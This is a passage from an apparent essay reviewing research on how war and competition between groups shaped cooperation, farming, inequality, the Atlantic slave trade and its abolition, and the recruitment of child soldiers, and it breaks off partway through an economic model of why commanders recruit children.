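*C* = 2*ks*[*F*/(1 − *F*) + 1/*n*]

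*F* is the share of genetic variance that lies between groups, *n* is the number of people in one generation of a group, and *s* measures how much having more altruists improves a group's chance of winning.

Bowles applied this to Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where researchers had recorded both the genes and the wars of neighbouring foragers. War caused about 21% of deaths among the Murngin. Because half the groups that fight lose, he took *k* to be twice that figure, or 0.41. With *F* at 0.04, *n* at 26 and *s* at 2, *C* is 0.13. Among the more peaceful Anbara, where war caused 4.5% of deaths, *C* is 0.03. Without competition between groups, even a cost of 0.03 would reduce altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in 150 generations.

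The value of *s*, which is how much altruists improve a group's chances, is a guess because nobody can measure it for prehistoric wars. If *s* is 2, a group with 10 percentage points fewer altruists than its rival would suffer 1.5 times as many deaths on average. If *s* were half as large, *C* would be too.

To estimate how many foragers died in war, Bowles used 15 archaeological sources and 8 ethnographic ones, leaving out peoples who relied heavily on farming or herding. War accounted for 14% of deaths on average, but the share ranged from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46% at a cemetery in Nubia. Archaeologists may prefer to study and publish violent sites, which would make the average too high. On the other hand, many wounds leave no mark on a skeleton. US Army surgeons who treated arrow wounds in the nineteenth century found that fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone.

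Researchers still disagree about how warlike early people were. Glowacki's *Myths About the Evolution of War* describes one side that believes war is ancient and probably shaped human evolution, and another that regards it as recent. The first side often points to chimpanzees, which kill members of neighbouring groups, and the second to bonobos, which are just as closely related to humans but are not known to kill this way.

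In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War* (2013), Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg argued against the view that war was frequent. They examined 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers. Lone killers committed more than half, and nearly two thirds resulted from accidents, executions within the group, family disputes or personal quarrels. Almost half of the killings came from the Tiwi, who are also one of Bowles's eight ethnographic cases.

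Bowles's argument depends on killings by outsiders, because a murder within a group does not help a more cooperative group replace a less cooperative one. He counted ambushes and revenge killings as war if a coalition from one group attacked another, so the deaths need not have come from pitched battles. But a skeleton with an arrowhead in it seldom shows whether the killer came from another group.

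Bowles also noted that the human population barely grew from about 120,000 to 20,000 years ago, although foragers living in peace can increase by more than 2% a year. Frequent war would help explain the slow growth, but so would disease and famine. He concluded that war could have supported costly altruism, but acknowledged that this does not prove it did.

### Courage, kindness and hostility

Winning wars takes particular virtues, which may not include kindness. In *"Heroism" in Warfare As a Functionally Specific Form of Altruism*, Smirnov, Arrow, Kennett and Orbell simulated four groups that went to war when they outgrew their resources. The side with more members willing to fight won and killed everyone on the other side. In one version, a single trait governed both fighting for the group and helping it in peacetime, while in the other the two could evolve separately.

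Each version of the simulation ran 10,000 times for 1,100 generations, with traits measured from 0 to 100%. When a single trait covered both helping neighbours, such as by nursing them, and heroism, the willingness to die for them in war, it ended at an average of 25%. When the traits were separate, helping ended at about 31% and heroism at 67%. War favoured heroism much more in these simulations, partly because heroism carries no disadvantage in years without a war, whereas helping puts people at a disadvantage in every generation.

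Hostility to outsiders also needs explaining, because it deprives people of trade, allies and help in a bad season. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) examined how this hostility might have evolved together with altruism. They used the term "parochial altruism" for a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group by being hostile to other groups.

People in their simulation are altruistic or selfish, and parochial or tolerant, which makes four types. There are 20 groups, each with 26 members in a generation, and a quarter of each generation moves to another group. The groups meet in pairs:

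1. The more parochial people there are in either group, the more likely the meeting is to be hostile. If it is peaceful, tolerant people on both sides gain from each other.
2. A hostile meeting is more likely to become a war if one side has a much larger share of parochial altruists, who are the only ones willing to fight.
3. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger side wins, it also kills some of the losing side's other members, and its own offspring take their places.

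Altruists make sacrifices to provide benefits that everyone in their group shares, and parochial people miss the gains from peaceful contact with outsiders. Selfish, tolerant people therefore do best inside any group, and neither altruism nor parochialism could survive alone. The two traits can survive together because parochial people start the conflicts that groups with many altruists win.

The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, most people were selfish and tolerant, only 4% were parochial altruists, and about a quarter of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds of people were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. Actual wars were most common between these states, when 40% to 70% of people were parochial altruists, because groups were then less evenly matched and so more likely to fight. The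 population could move from the peaceful state to the warlike one in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

War killed 3.6% of each generation in the warlike state, far below Bowles's estimate for real foragers, so the result does not depend on extreme violence. But few people were both altruistic and tolerant in either state, since the self-sacrifice that competition between groups produced did not come with goodwill to strangers, and people in the peaceful state were tolerant but not very generous.

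Choi and Bowles did not claim to have found genes for any of these traits, and they pointed out that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders. In an experiment they cite from Papua New Guinea, people gave more to members of their own language group and punished unfairness towards that group more severely when the offender came from another one. These results fit the model, but a culture that teaches people to put their own group first could also produce them.

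### When customs compete

Migration makes groups genetically alike, but their customs can stay different because newcomers can learn the local rules and their neighbours may punish them if they do not. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can sustain almost any norm, so neighbouring groups can keep very different ones for a long time. Customs can then spread because the groups that follow them outlast or outgrow other groups, or because other groups imitate them. This process is called cultural group selection.

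This version of the theory does not require anyone to sacrifice their interests. If people lose more by breaking a norm than by following it, selfish people will follow it too, and competition between groups affects only which norms survive. A group that punishes theft may displace one that expects its members to hold ruinously expensive funerals, even if people in both groups are equally selfish.

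In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson tested whether groups disappear fast enough for rivalry between them to spread cooperation. They searched anthropologists' accounts of New Guinea for groups that had disappeared. A clan usually disappeared after losing a war, when the survivors scattered to live with relatives elsewhere. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that among one people, the Mae Enga, 18% of clans disappeared every 25-year generation. Across the peoples studied, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. Zhang and Mace (2021), in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, give a lower overall figure from the same research, 10% in 25 years.

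Half of the original clans would be gone in about a century at the median rate, but it would take more than a thousand years at the lowest rate. Even at the faster rates, a custom would spread slowly, because many clans lose for reasons unrelated to their customs. Soltis and his colleagues estimated that a helpful custom would need at least 500 years to spread this way. War might therefore help explain changes over millennia, but not a reform that a society adopts within a generation.

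Turchin points out another difficulty for the theory. Whole cultures rarely died out in New Guinea, even though clans often did. When one Mae Enga clan drives out another with much the same customs, the customs of the region hardly change. The theory works best where groups with different rules fight each other. A standard example is the expansion of the Nuer in what is now South Sudan. The Nuer could gather more people for war than the neighbouring Dinka, and they killed some of the Dinka and absorbed many more. Zhang and Mace describe this as a common outcome of conquest, in which the losers survive as members of the winning group but may lose their customs.

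In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020), Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew tested whether people cooperate most readily with those who share their norms, as they should if competition between groups with different norms produced cooperation. They asked 759 people from nine clans of four herding peoples in Kenya (the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana) about their norms, their beliefs and their willingness to cooperate with members of other groups. The more alike two groups were in culture, the more willing their members were to cooperate with each other.

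This is what the theory predicts, but the direction of causation is hard to establish. Groups already on good terms may borrow each other's customs, and people may find it easier to deal with others who share their expectations. The answers also record what people said they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejected most of these ideas in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). He argued that groups do not reproduce as organisms do, so calling a successful society's growth "selection" adds little to an ordinary history of it. He also doubted that people evolved an instinct to sacrifice themselves for a group. He argued that people help their groups when it benefits them or their relatives, or improves their reputation, and that when armies need men to die, officers often have to force or deceive them. He expected selection to have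 made people good at persuading others to make sacrifices.

The objection is stronger against genetic models like Bowles's than against cultural ones. Boyd now describes cultural group selection as competition between stable social arrangements, and does not expect it to make people altruists. But Pinker's point about coercion still matters. A group can win a war with conscripts and slaves, so its victory does not prove that its members cared for each other.

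Groups can also improve their rules without a rival. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Turkish fishing port of Alanya, where in the 1970s people were overfishing and quarrelling over the best spots. After about ten years of trial and error, they agreed on a system for allocating fishing spots that made cheating easy to detect. No other group had conquered or outgrown them. Competition between groups is therefore one way cooperative institutions spread, and often not the quickest.

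### War and the growth of large states

Spencer believed that only force had joined small tribes into large ones and large tribes into nations. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), a team led by Peter Turchin compared this idea with competing explanations, using Seshat, a databank of facts about past societies. They measured complexity by a state's size, its levels of hierarchy and how specialised its government was.

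The team tested which of 17 possible causes, including farming, public works, religion and class conflict, predicted later growth in complexity, trying more than 100,000 combinations. Productive farming together with new military technology predicted growth best, especially iron weapons and cavalry, which spread widely in the first millennium BCE. A state with mounted enemies had good reason to become larger and better organised, and productive farms could feed its soldiers and officials.

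In an earlier study, *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin and other colleagues simulated the same process on a map of Africa and Eurasia. In their model, war spread outwards from the steppe along with horses. States that lost wars lost territory, and the institutions that held large states together decayed where war was less intense. The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation in where large states existed between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE.

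Historians have criticised the data. In 2019 a group that included Turchin used Seshat to argue that belief in moralising gods appeared after societies became complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (2021) that the group had treated missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence of their absence in 61% of the records, and that correcting this reversed the result. The group retracted its 2019 paper and later published a new analysis that supported the original conclusion.

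That mistake does not directly affect the work on warfare, since iron weapons and harness leave much more durable evidence than beliefs do. A harder problem is that cavalry and iron show what armies could do, not how often they fought. A society that adopts one foreign invention may also adopt others, so military technology may partly reflect contact with rich neighbours.

The results are also weak evidence about kindness or fairness, since size, hierarchy and administration can grow under a brutal ruler. A large state may stop its villages from raiding each other and give strangers a court to settle their disputes. It can also collect taxes by force and send larger armies abroad. If Turchin and his colleagues are right, war created institutions that could make millions of people cooperate, even against their will.

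### Cooperation after a war

The models describe changes over many generations, but war also seems to change the people who live through it. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), Michal Bauer, Christopher Blattman, Julie Chytilová and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies based on surveys and experiments from more than 40 countries. People who had suffered more violence tended to participate more in their communities afterwards, for example by joining local groups, and often behaved more generously in experiments.

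The link between exposure to wartime violence and later cooperation could be misleading if attackers singled out community leaders, who would have been active anyway. Many of the studies therefore compared people within the same village, or looked at violence that struck more or less at random, and still found the link. But comparing neighbours cannot show whether a whole country cooperates more than it would have in peace. It also leaves out the dead and, usually, those who fled and never returned.

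*War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases* (Bauer et al., 2014) reports experiments in which children in Georgia, soon after the 2008 war, and adults in Sierra Leone, years after its civil war, divided rewards between themselves and an anonymous partner. People who had experienced the war most directly between about the ages of 7 and 20 shared more equally with members of their own group, but were no more generous to outsiders. This resembles the parochial altruism in the simulations, but it develops within a lifetime, so it involves learning or a reaction to danger, whatever its evolutionary origin.

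Other research is less encouraging about trust. Dominic Rohner, Mathias Thoenig and Fabrizio Zilibotti found in *Seeds of distrust* (2013) that more intense fighting in Uganda reduced people's trust in others and strengthened their ethnic identity. Charlotte Fiedler, in *What Do We Know about How Armed Conflict Affects Social Cohesion?* (2023), reviewed more studies than Bauer and his colleagues had and judged the early optimism premature. Violence often increased political participation, but most of the evidence suggested that it reduced trust.

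Sometimes the generosity does reach outsiders. More than 200,000 people fled Ivory Coast for Liberia during the crisis of 2010 and 2011. Alexandra Hartman and Benjamin Morse studied about 1,500 Liberians in the area for *Violence, Empathy and Altruism* (2020). Those who had suffered violence in Liberia's own civil war took in more refugees, and a larger share of their guests came from other ethnic groups and religions. Hartman and Morse attributed this to empathy with people in distress. But the refugees were not the hosts' enemies, so this does not show that victims of a war become more generous to the side that attacked them.

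## How competition spreads practices that its participants would not choose

Two states may both want smaller armies, but neither dares to cut back while the other stays armed. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) calls such contests multipolar traps. Each side gains an advantage by giving up something it values, so all of them give it up and none ends ahead. The title refers to the god to whom the Carthaginians supposedly sacrificed their children in return for victory in war. Alexander named the trap after a god partly to emphasise that nobody is in charge of it.

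### How the trap works

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that stops the waste costs $300 a month. If every owner runs one, each earns $700. An owner who disconnects his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 through his own pollution. He earns $999 while everyone else drops to $699, and the others start to copy him.

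An owner gains $299 by disconnecting, however many others have already done it. Once 300 owners have disconnected, they earn $700 each, the same as when everyone had a filter, and the 700 who kept their filters earn $400 each. Each of those 700 can still gain by disconnecting, so owners keep doing it until all 1,000 earn nothing.

Alexander thought the same thing happens whenever competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they care about. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest copy them or disappear. Once everyone has made it, nobody has an edge, and all have lost what they gave up. Then someone finds another value to sacrifice. He concluded that this would continue until competitors had traded away everything that could bring them an advantage. *Notes From Moloch*, a commentary on the essay, adds an example. Some American schools moved the start of the year from late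 August to early August to give pupils more time to prepare for standardised tests. If every school does so, none gains in the rankings and all the children lose part of their summer.

The fish farmers can foresee the outcome, but a trap can also catch people who never face a choice. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* recasts Alexander's idea as a prisoner's dilemma in a population under selection, like the one in which defectors replaced cooperators. A group may refuse for centuries to give up something it values, until a larger group that gave it up takes its land.

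### What holds it back

Alexander listed four restraints to explain why competition has not already destroyed everything people value. He called three of them bad reasons because he expected technology to remove them, and he put his hopes in the fourth, coordination.

| Restraint | How it protects values | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Spare resources | People with more than they need can afford art, leisure and generosity | Populations may grow until there is nothing to spare |
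| Physical limits | Exhausted workers produce little, so working them to death does not pay | Drugs and electronic tracking could push the limits back |
| Competition to please people | Firms need customers and workers, and politicians need votes | Firms can deceive their customers and replace their workers with machines |
| Coordination | Laws, customs and agreements penalise those who break ranks | Governments are in competition too |

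Coffee growers usually do well by selling coffee that people like. But suppose they discover a pesticide that raises yields but slowly makes customers ill. Until customers or regulators find out, growers who use it can undercut those who don't.

Alexander doubted that a well-run community could protect itself for long by banning such practices, since outsiders who allowed them would eventually overtake it. He thought only a power above all the competitors could end the contest for good. A human world ruler might be a tyrant, so he hoped people would build a superintelligent AI that shared their values.

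Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that most of Alexander's examples end less badly than the theory predicts. Kingdoms don't reliably expand until they break, most countries spend a moderate share of their income on their armies, and coffee rarely contains poison. He thought that people who despair about such traps assume perfect competition, which in economics means a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information and nothing to stop new firms from entering. Few contests come close to this, so most competitors have some slack, meaning they can depart from the most competitive behaviour without being eliminated.

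Mowshowitz also suspected that people who sacrifice everything for success often do it to be seen doing it, and gain little or no efficiency. He admitted that he had not yet justified this, and accepted that a good record so far would be no protection against a very powerful AI. His examples are therefore evidence against the view that competition is already destroying everything, but weaker evidence against Alexander's forecast, because Alexander agreed that the restraints have worked until now.

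The forecast has its own weakness, because competition endangers a value only if giving it up brings an advantage. Competitors often need several qualities at once. A candidate with a good smile and no competence may win one election but can lose the next, so voters limit how far appearance can replace competence. Competitors can also agree to stop competing. In early 2000, PayPal and Elon Musk's company X.com agreed to merge after their staff had been working punishing hours to beat each other. Mergers and cartels can relieve this pressure on competitors, but they can also harm customers.

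Physical limits, on the other hand, may be a weaker restraint than Alexander supposed. He believed that slaves produced more when their owners treated them fairly well, and that the plantations of the American South were an inefficient exception. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that those plantations were highly productive, largely because overseers forced gangs of slaves to work at an intense pace. Other historians dispute how much gangs contributed, but most now agree that slavery was already profitable for owners with the technology of the time.

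### Farming and the people it displaced

The spread of farming is one of Alexander's examples. Guive Assadi also uses it in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* to illustrate what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. According to *Spread of the cycles*, people took up farming independently at least six to ten times in roughly the past 12,000 years. It then spread to most of the world.

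It is doubtful that people took up farming because it was an easier way to get food. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, Bowles (2011) estimated how many calories an hour's work produced, using archaeological evidence and records of foragers and of farmers who had plenty of land but only hand tools. According to Bowles's announcement of the study, foragers were about 50% more productive, which means that farmers got about two thirds as much food per hour. The Associated Press (2011) put the figure at three fifths. Neither figure is exact, because recent foragers may differ from ancient ones in their tools and the quality of their land, but the gap is large enough to support the doubt.

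Farmers got more food from each piece of land than foragers did. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. The farmers may work longer hours and eat worse, but if the two groups fight over the next valley, the farmers can send ten times as many men. The foragers can then move, die or take up farming. Bowles thought farming owed its early success to "social, military, and demographic advantages" of this kind.

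That explains the spread of farming better than its origin. *Spread of the cycles* describes one possible beginning. When few people live in an area, foraging yields more for the same work than farming. As their numbers grow, each extra hour of hunting or gathering brings in less, while farmers with spare land can keep clearing more of it at much the same return. At some density, growing a little food becomes worthwhile, and people can give it up again if their numbers fall, as some did. But there is evidence that in some places where foragers took up farming, populations were shrinking and the climate was becoming better for crops, so crowding cannot have been the cause there.

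Farming was hard to abandon once it had succeeded. A family that planted some grain to get through a bad season may have been better off that year. If more of its children and its neighbours' children then survived, the valley soon held more people than foraging could feed. Each step could make sense for the people who took it, even if their descendants worked harder for the same food.

### What the bones show

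In the 1980s, researchers comparing skeletons from before and after the transition to farming found that people in many regions became shorter and showed more signs of bone disease. Later work has mostly confirmed this, according to the review in *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, although in a few places height did not fall and in some it briefly rose. Early farmers ate a narrower range of foods and ran a greater risk of famine. Living closer together also spread infections. In New Scientist (2011), Bowles pointed out that crowding and contact with animals could have made farmers ill even if their fields had produced plenty, so small skeletons do not prove that farming was a poor way to get food.

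The damage lasted a long time in some regions. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured the skeletons of 407 adults from foraging and farming populations in central and south-eastern Europe. They found that growth was stunted after the transition to farming and recovered gradually over 6,000 years, or about 240 generations.

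However, height depends on genes as well as food. When farming spread to Europe, farmers from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, largely replaced or absorbed the foragers. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that the foragers had more of the genetic variants associated with being tall. Some of the fall in height would therefore have happened even if the farmers had eaten as well as the foragers.

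In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two causes. They used DNA and bones from 167 prehistoric Europeans to compare each person's actual height with the height their genes predicted. Relative to the foragers before them, early farmers were about 3.8 cm shorter than expected. Adjusting for broader differences in ancestry reduced the gap to 2.8 cm, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 12% of the time even if farming had made no difference. The result still suggests that farmers' health was worse, but it is much weaker evidence than the raw difference in height.

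*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that early farmers in the central Mediterranean were small but their numbers grew, probably because women had children closer together. The researchers suggested that the farmers' bodies put energy into reproduction rather than growth. If so, the same change that left individuals worse nourished also helped their way of life spread.

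The scientist Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it. Whether it was bad depends on what one counts. Foragers lost many of their infants and could die violently, and height is a poor measure of friendship or freedom. Mowshowitz remarks that farming worked out in the end, and most people alive today could not exist without it. Anyone who thinks more lives are better may regard the transition as a gain from the start. But none of this helped the foragers who lost their land or the early farmers with aching joints, and the later benefits cannot explain why farming replaced foraging.

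### How unequal societies can spread

The levelling customs of foragers, such as sharing meat, mostly disappeared as societies with permanent upper and lower classes spread across the world. In *The Spread of Inequality*, Rogers, Deshpande and Feldman (2011) asked whether such societies could have spread without being better organised or better liked.

The computer simulation has 100 separate sites, each producing up to 20,000 units of food a year. A person needs 40, so a site can support about 500 people. In an egalitarian society, everyone shares shortages equally. A stratified society has five classes of equal size, and the highest gets up to ten times as much as the lowest and takes its share first. All the societies get food the same way, and none of them fight.

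When harvests are steady, the egalitarian populations grow larger and crash less often than the stratified ones, and they seldom die out. In the stratified populations, the upper class feels food shortages last and keeps having children while food is running out, so the population never settles. But this instability also makes people leave. Rogers and colleagues ran a series of trials that each started with five societies of each kind and 90 empty sites, and let 65 people move to a new site whenever conditions at home became bad enough. The stratified societies had more crises, so they sent out more migrants and took most of the empty land.

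Unsteady harvests give stratified societies a further advantage. In a very bad year, an egalitarian society may lose everyone because all its members go equally hungry. A stratified society lasts longer because it puts nearly all the risk on the poor, who die in such years while the rich survive to rebuild it.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that migrants take their class system with them, although people fleeing hunger at the bottom of a society might prefer to leave it behind. The second is that people move between classes every year, which refills each class. Without this movement, the lower classes died out one by one, leaving a single class with a stable population. The simulation therefore shows how inequality could spread if something else sustains it.

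Rogers and colleagues then compared their predictions with 15 archaeological case studies. Only two, the Levant and the Intermontane Plateau in North America, contradicted the model. The researchers claimed only modest support, however, because they had judged the cases themselves and could not test the match statistically. Their results are also less one-sided than the title suggests, since stratified societies died out more often than egalitarian ones once every site was full and harvests were steady. To keep expanding, stratified societies would then have needed conquest, which the simulation leaves out.

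Migration can also limit inequality. In the model from *Modelling the role of environmental circumscription in the evolution of inequality*, a leader can take more from his followers when leaving is difficult, and inequality grows faster. Inequality tends to stay lower on open plains, where groups have many neighbours, than in isolated valleys. Fair bargains between hunting partners also depend on the freedom to leave. If both models are right, discontented people would have carried inequality into empty land, and as that land filled, their descendants would have found it harder to escape.

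### Guns and captives

In the Atlantic slave trade, competition spread slave raiding much faster than it had spread farming. Between the early sixteenth century and the 1860s, ships carried about 12.5 million captives from Africa. European traders usually bought captives on the coast from African rulers and merchants rather than going inland to seize people themselves. They often paid with guns and gunpowder, which the sellers could use to capture more people. Historians call this the gun-slave cycle.

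Suppose two neighbouring kingdoms can get guns only by selling captives. Each ruler can raid the other's villages or refuse to. The points below stand for a ruler's wealth and security.

| | Neighbour refuses | Neighbour raids |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruler refuses** | 5 | 0 |
| **Ruler raids** | 6 | 2 |

The two rulers face a prisoner's dilemma, so both raid and get 2 points each, although they would get 5 each if both refused. A ruler who refuses while his neighbour raids has no guns and loses his people to someone who has them.

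Some rulers may not have wanted to raid a peaceful neighbour. Suppose that doing so earned them only 4 points, because they valued the peace or feared revenge. Each would then refuse to raid if he were certain that the other would refuse too. But if the chance of the other refusing is *q*, refusing brings 5*q* points on average and raiding brings 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so refusing is better only when *q* is above two thirds. Two rulers who both prefer peace may still raid because neither trusts the other enough. The table also leaves out the captives, who lose everything in any round with a raid.

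Some rulers tried to limit the slave trade. In 1526 King Afonso I of Kongo, who had sold captives himself, complained to the king of Portugal that traders were carrying off his subjects, including nobles and members of his own family. The rulers of Benin restricted the export of male captives for much of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Benin was a strong state and could sell pepper, ivory and cloth instead, so it was freer to refuse than weaker neighbours were.

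The economic historian Warren Whatley tested the cycle in *The Gun-Slave Hypothesis and the 18th Century British Slave Trade* (2018). He compared yearly records of British gunpowder shipped to Africa with the number of captives British ships took away. Over the century the two rose and fell together. When gunpowder imports were higher than this long-run relationship predicted, more captives followed. The additional captives then brought in more gunpowder for another two or three years.

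Gunpowder and captives could also have risen together because planters in the Americas wanted more slaves and traders shipped more of everything to pay for them. To test this, Whatley repeated the analysis 17 times with harmless goods in place of gunpowder, and did not find the same effect. He also looked at what happened when Britain's gunpowder makers had spare capacity and powder to get rid of. More gunpowder then went to Africa for reasons that had little to do with events there, and exports of captives still increased.

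This is good evidence that gunpowder helped raiders take captives, but weaker evidence for the trap, because the shipping records would look the same whether rulers armed themselves out of fear or greed. The historian John Thornton argues that African states often fought for their own political reasons and were not forced into the trade by a need for guns. In Alexander's trap every competitor ends up worse off, whereas many rulers and merchants became rich from the slave trade, as did European shippers and American planters. The trade probably trapped many of the communities that lived in fear of their neighbours, but others kept it going because they profited.

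### The mistrust it left behind

Armies took captives for the slave trades in raids, but people also kidnapped their neighbours, tricked acquaintances into going to the coast, and sometimes sold their own relatives. To test whether this had a lasting effect, Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon's *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011) combined estimates of how many people each ethnic group had lost to the Atlantic and Indian Ocean slave trades with a 2005 survey of more than 20,000 people in 17 African countries. Members of the groups that had lost the most people trusted others the least, including their neighbours and relatives.

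The mistrust might have come first, since people who already distrusted one another may have been readier to sell one another. Nunn and Wantchekon dealt with this by using each group's historical distance from the coast. Groups near the sea lost more people because ships could reach them, however trusting they were, and their descendants are less trusting today. Living near the coast might also have reduced trust in other ways, perhaps through later contact with Europeans. So they looked for the same pattern in Asia, where the slave trades they studied had not taken place, and did not find it.

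The researchers also tested whether people had inherited mistrust or were reacting to bad courts and officials where they lived. Many Africans no longer live where their ancestors did, so the researchers could compare the losses of a person's ethnic group with the losses of the place where that person now lives. Both mattered, but the ethnic group's losses mattered about twice as much, which suggests that parents passed on much of the mistrust to their children.

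Historical ethnic groups can be matched only roughly to present-day ones. Neighbouring groups also resemble each other, so the data contain fewer independent cases than people. Coastal Africa differed from the interior in its cities, missions and colonial governments, and a comparison with Asia cannot rule out all of these differences as explanations. Still, the finding helps explain why the effects of violence vary. War often made people more generous to their own group, but in the slave trade the danger could come from inside the group, and people seem to have learned to be wary of everyone. That would have made it harder for neighbours to agree to stop raiding, since each needed to trust the other to stop.

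### How Britain gave up the slave trade

In the eighteenth century, British ships carried more captives across the Atlantic than any other country's. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and then spent decades trying to stop other countries from continuing it, which suggests that Britain did not always put gain ahead of its values.

The historian Eric Williams explained abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) by arguing that it cost Britain little, because its sugar colonies had been in decline since American independence. Seymour Drescher disputed this in *Econocide* (1977), using trade statistics to show that the colonies' share of British trade was at least as large in the early 1800s as before the American Revolution. He also showed that planters had new land to cultivate with slave labor. In his view, Britain ended a business that was still growing. David Beck Ryden later defended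 part of Williams's argument, pointing out that a glut of sugar had lowered planters' profits in the years just before 1807. That may have weakened the planters in Parliament, but a few years of low profits do not show that the industry had lost its value.

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost about 1.8% of national income a year for 60 years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. The financial figure includes lost trade and higher sugar prices as well as the ships that patrolled the African coast, so it depends on guesses about what would have happened to the sugar trade without the campaign. Even half that amount would be a great deal for a country to spend on foreigners. To explain the spending, Kaufmann and Pape emphasised religious reformers rather than a general love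 of humanity. These reformers saw slavery as a national sin and had enough votes in a closely divided Parliament to make governments listen.

Britain could afford its campaign against the slave trade. An economy that grows by 2% a year makes up a steady loss of 1.8% of its income in about a year, so the campaign did not put Britain at risk of falling behind its rivals. Rivals also could not immediately take over the business that British merchants gave up, because Britain had destroyed much of the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in 1805 and the Napoleonic Wars kept French and Dutch slavers at home.

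Planters in Britain's colonies could no longer import slaves after 1807, and Parliament freed those they had in the 1830s. Their competitors in Cuba and Brazil went on buying captives, and slavers carried roughly 3 million more people from Africa after Britain left the trade. In 1846 Parliament began to remove the tariffs that protected the colonies' sugar, and many of their plantations failed as a result. In the sugar market, producers who kept slavery outcompeted those who had lost it, much as Alexander's theory predicts. Britain as a whole was not outcompeted in this way because most of its wealth came from other things.

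Abolition depended on British opinion as well as British power. Britain had been a leading naval power for most of the century in which it dominated the slave trade, and had used that power to protect the trade. Then opinion at home changed. In 1792 about 400,000 people signed petitions to Parliament against the trade, many of them in towns that made money from it. The campaigners' values led Britain to turn its power against the trade, and it was strong enough to do this without being ruined.

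It also allowed Britain to change the choices that other countries faced. Britain paid Spain £400,000 for a treaty against the slave trade in 1817, which Spanish officials in Cuba largely ignored. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and within about two years Brazil had almost stopped importing captives. This was the kind of coordination Alexander put his hopes in, but Britain imposed much of it by force.

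Slavery could end without the help of a great power. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, enslaved people rebelled in 1791, defeated the armies sent against them and founded Haiti in 1804. They had no resources to spare and were fighting for their own freedom, so a rich country's generosity does not explain their success. But other states kept Haiti isolated, and in 1825 France sent warships to demand 150 million francs for the planters' losses, many times the Haitian government's annual revenue.

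## Why armed groups recruit children

Hardly anyone today defends sending children into battle, whereas slavery and the slave trade had open defenders for centuries. Yet the UN's *Children and armed conflict* (2026) records that armed forces and armed groups recruited or used at least 6,607 children in 2025. Child soldiering is therefore a good test of whether military competition can sustain a practice that nearly everyone condemns. If children help a group survive, disapproval alone is unlikely to stop the group from recruiting them.

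UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, defines a child soldier as anyone under 18 whom an armed group recruits or uses, which includes cooks, porters and spies as well as fighters. *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion* (Beber and Blattman, 2013) examines 12 armed groups in Liberia, Sierra Leone, Colombia and Uganda for which survey data existed. In half of them, at least one recruit in five was 14 or younger.

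It is puzzling that armed groups recruit children, because most 13-year-olds cannot carry as much, march as far or shoot as accurately as a man of 21. Some writers point out that modern rifles are light enough for children to use, and others that poor countries have many children, but neither fact explains why groups with the same rifles and equally young populations differ widely in how many children they recruit. The political scientists Bernd Beber and Christopher Blattman therefore asked what a commander gains by recruiting children.

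### A commander's choice

Their model draws on the economics of firms, where employers cannot watch every worker all the time. The model has one leader and one possible recruit.

1. The leader chooses an adult or a child, and sets what the recruit will get if a raid succeeds (*G*) or fails (*B*). A positive number is a reward and a negative one a punishment.
2. The recruit decides how much effort to make, *a*, which lies between 0 and 1. The leader cannot see it.
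3. The raid succeeds with probability *ta*, where *t* is the recruit's ability. An adult's ability is 1, and a child's is usually lower.
4. The recruit stays only if life in the group looks at least as good as leaving, given the danger of trying to escape and whatever waits at home.

Effort costs the recruit *a*², so he expects *taG* + (1 − *ta*)*B* − *a*². A successful raid is worth 1 to the leader. If the leader rewards success and punishes failure, he expects:

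*ta*(1 − *G*²) − (1 − *ta*)*kB*²

Here *k* is how much the leader loses by punishing relative to what he loses by rewarding. It is high if he would lose his supporters, his funds or his freedom for being cruel, and low if nobody he depends on objects.

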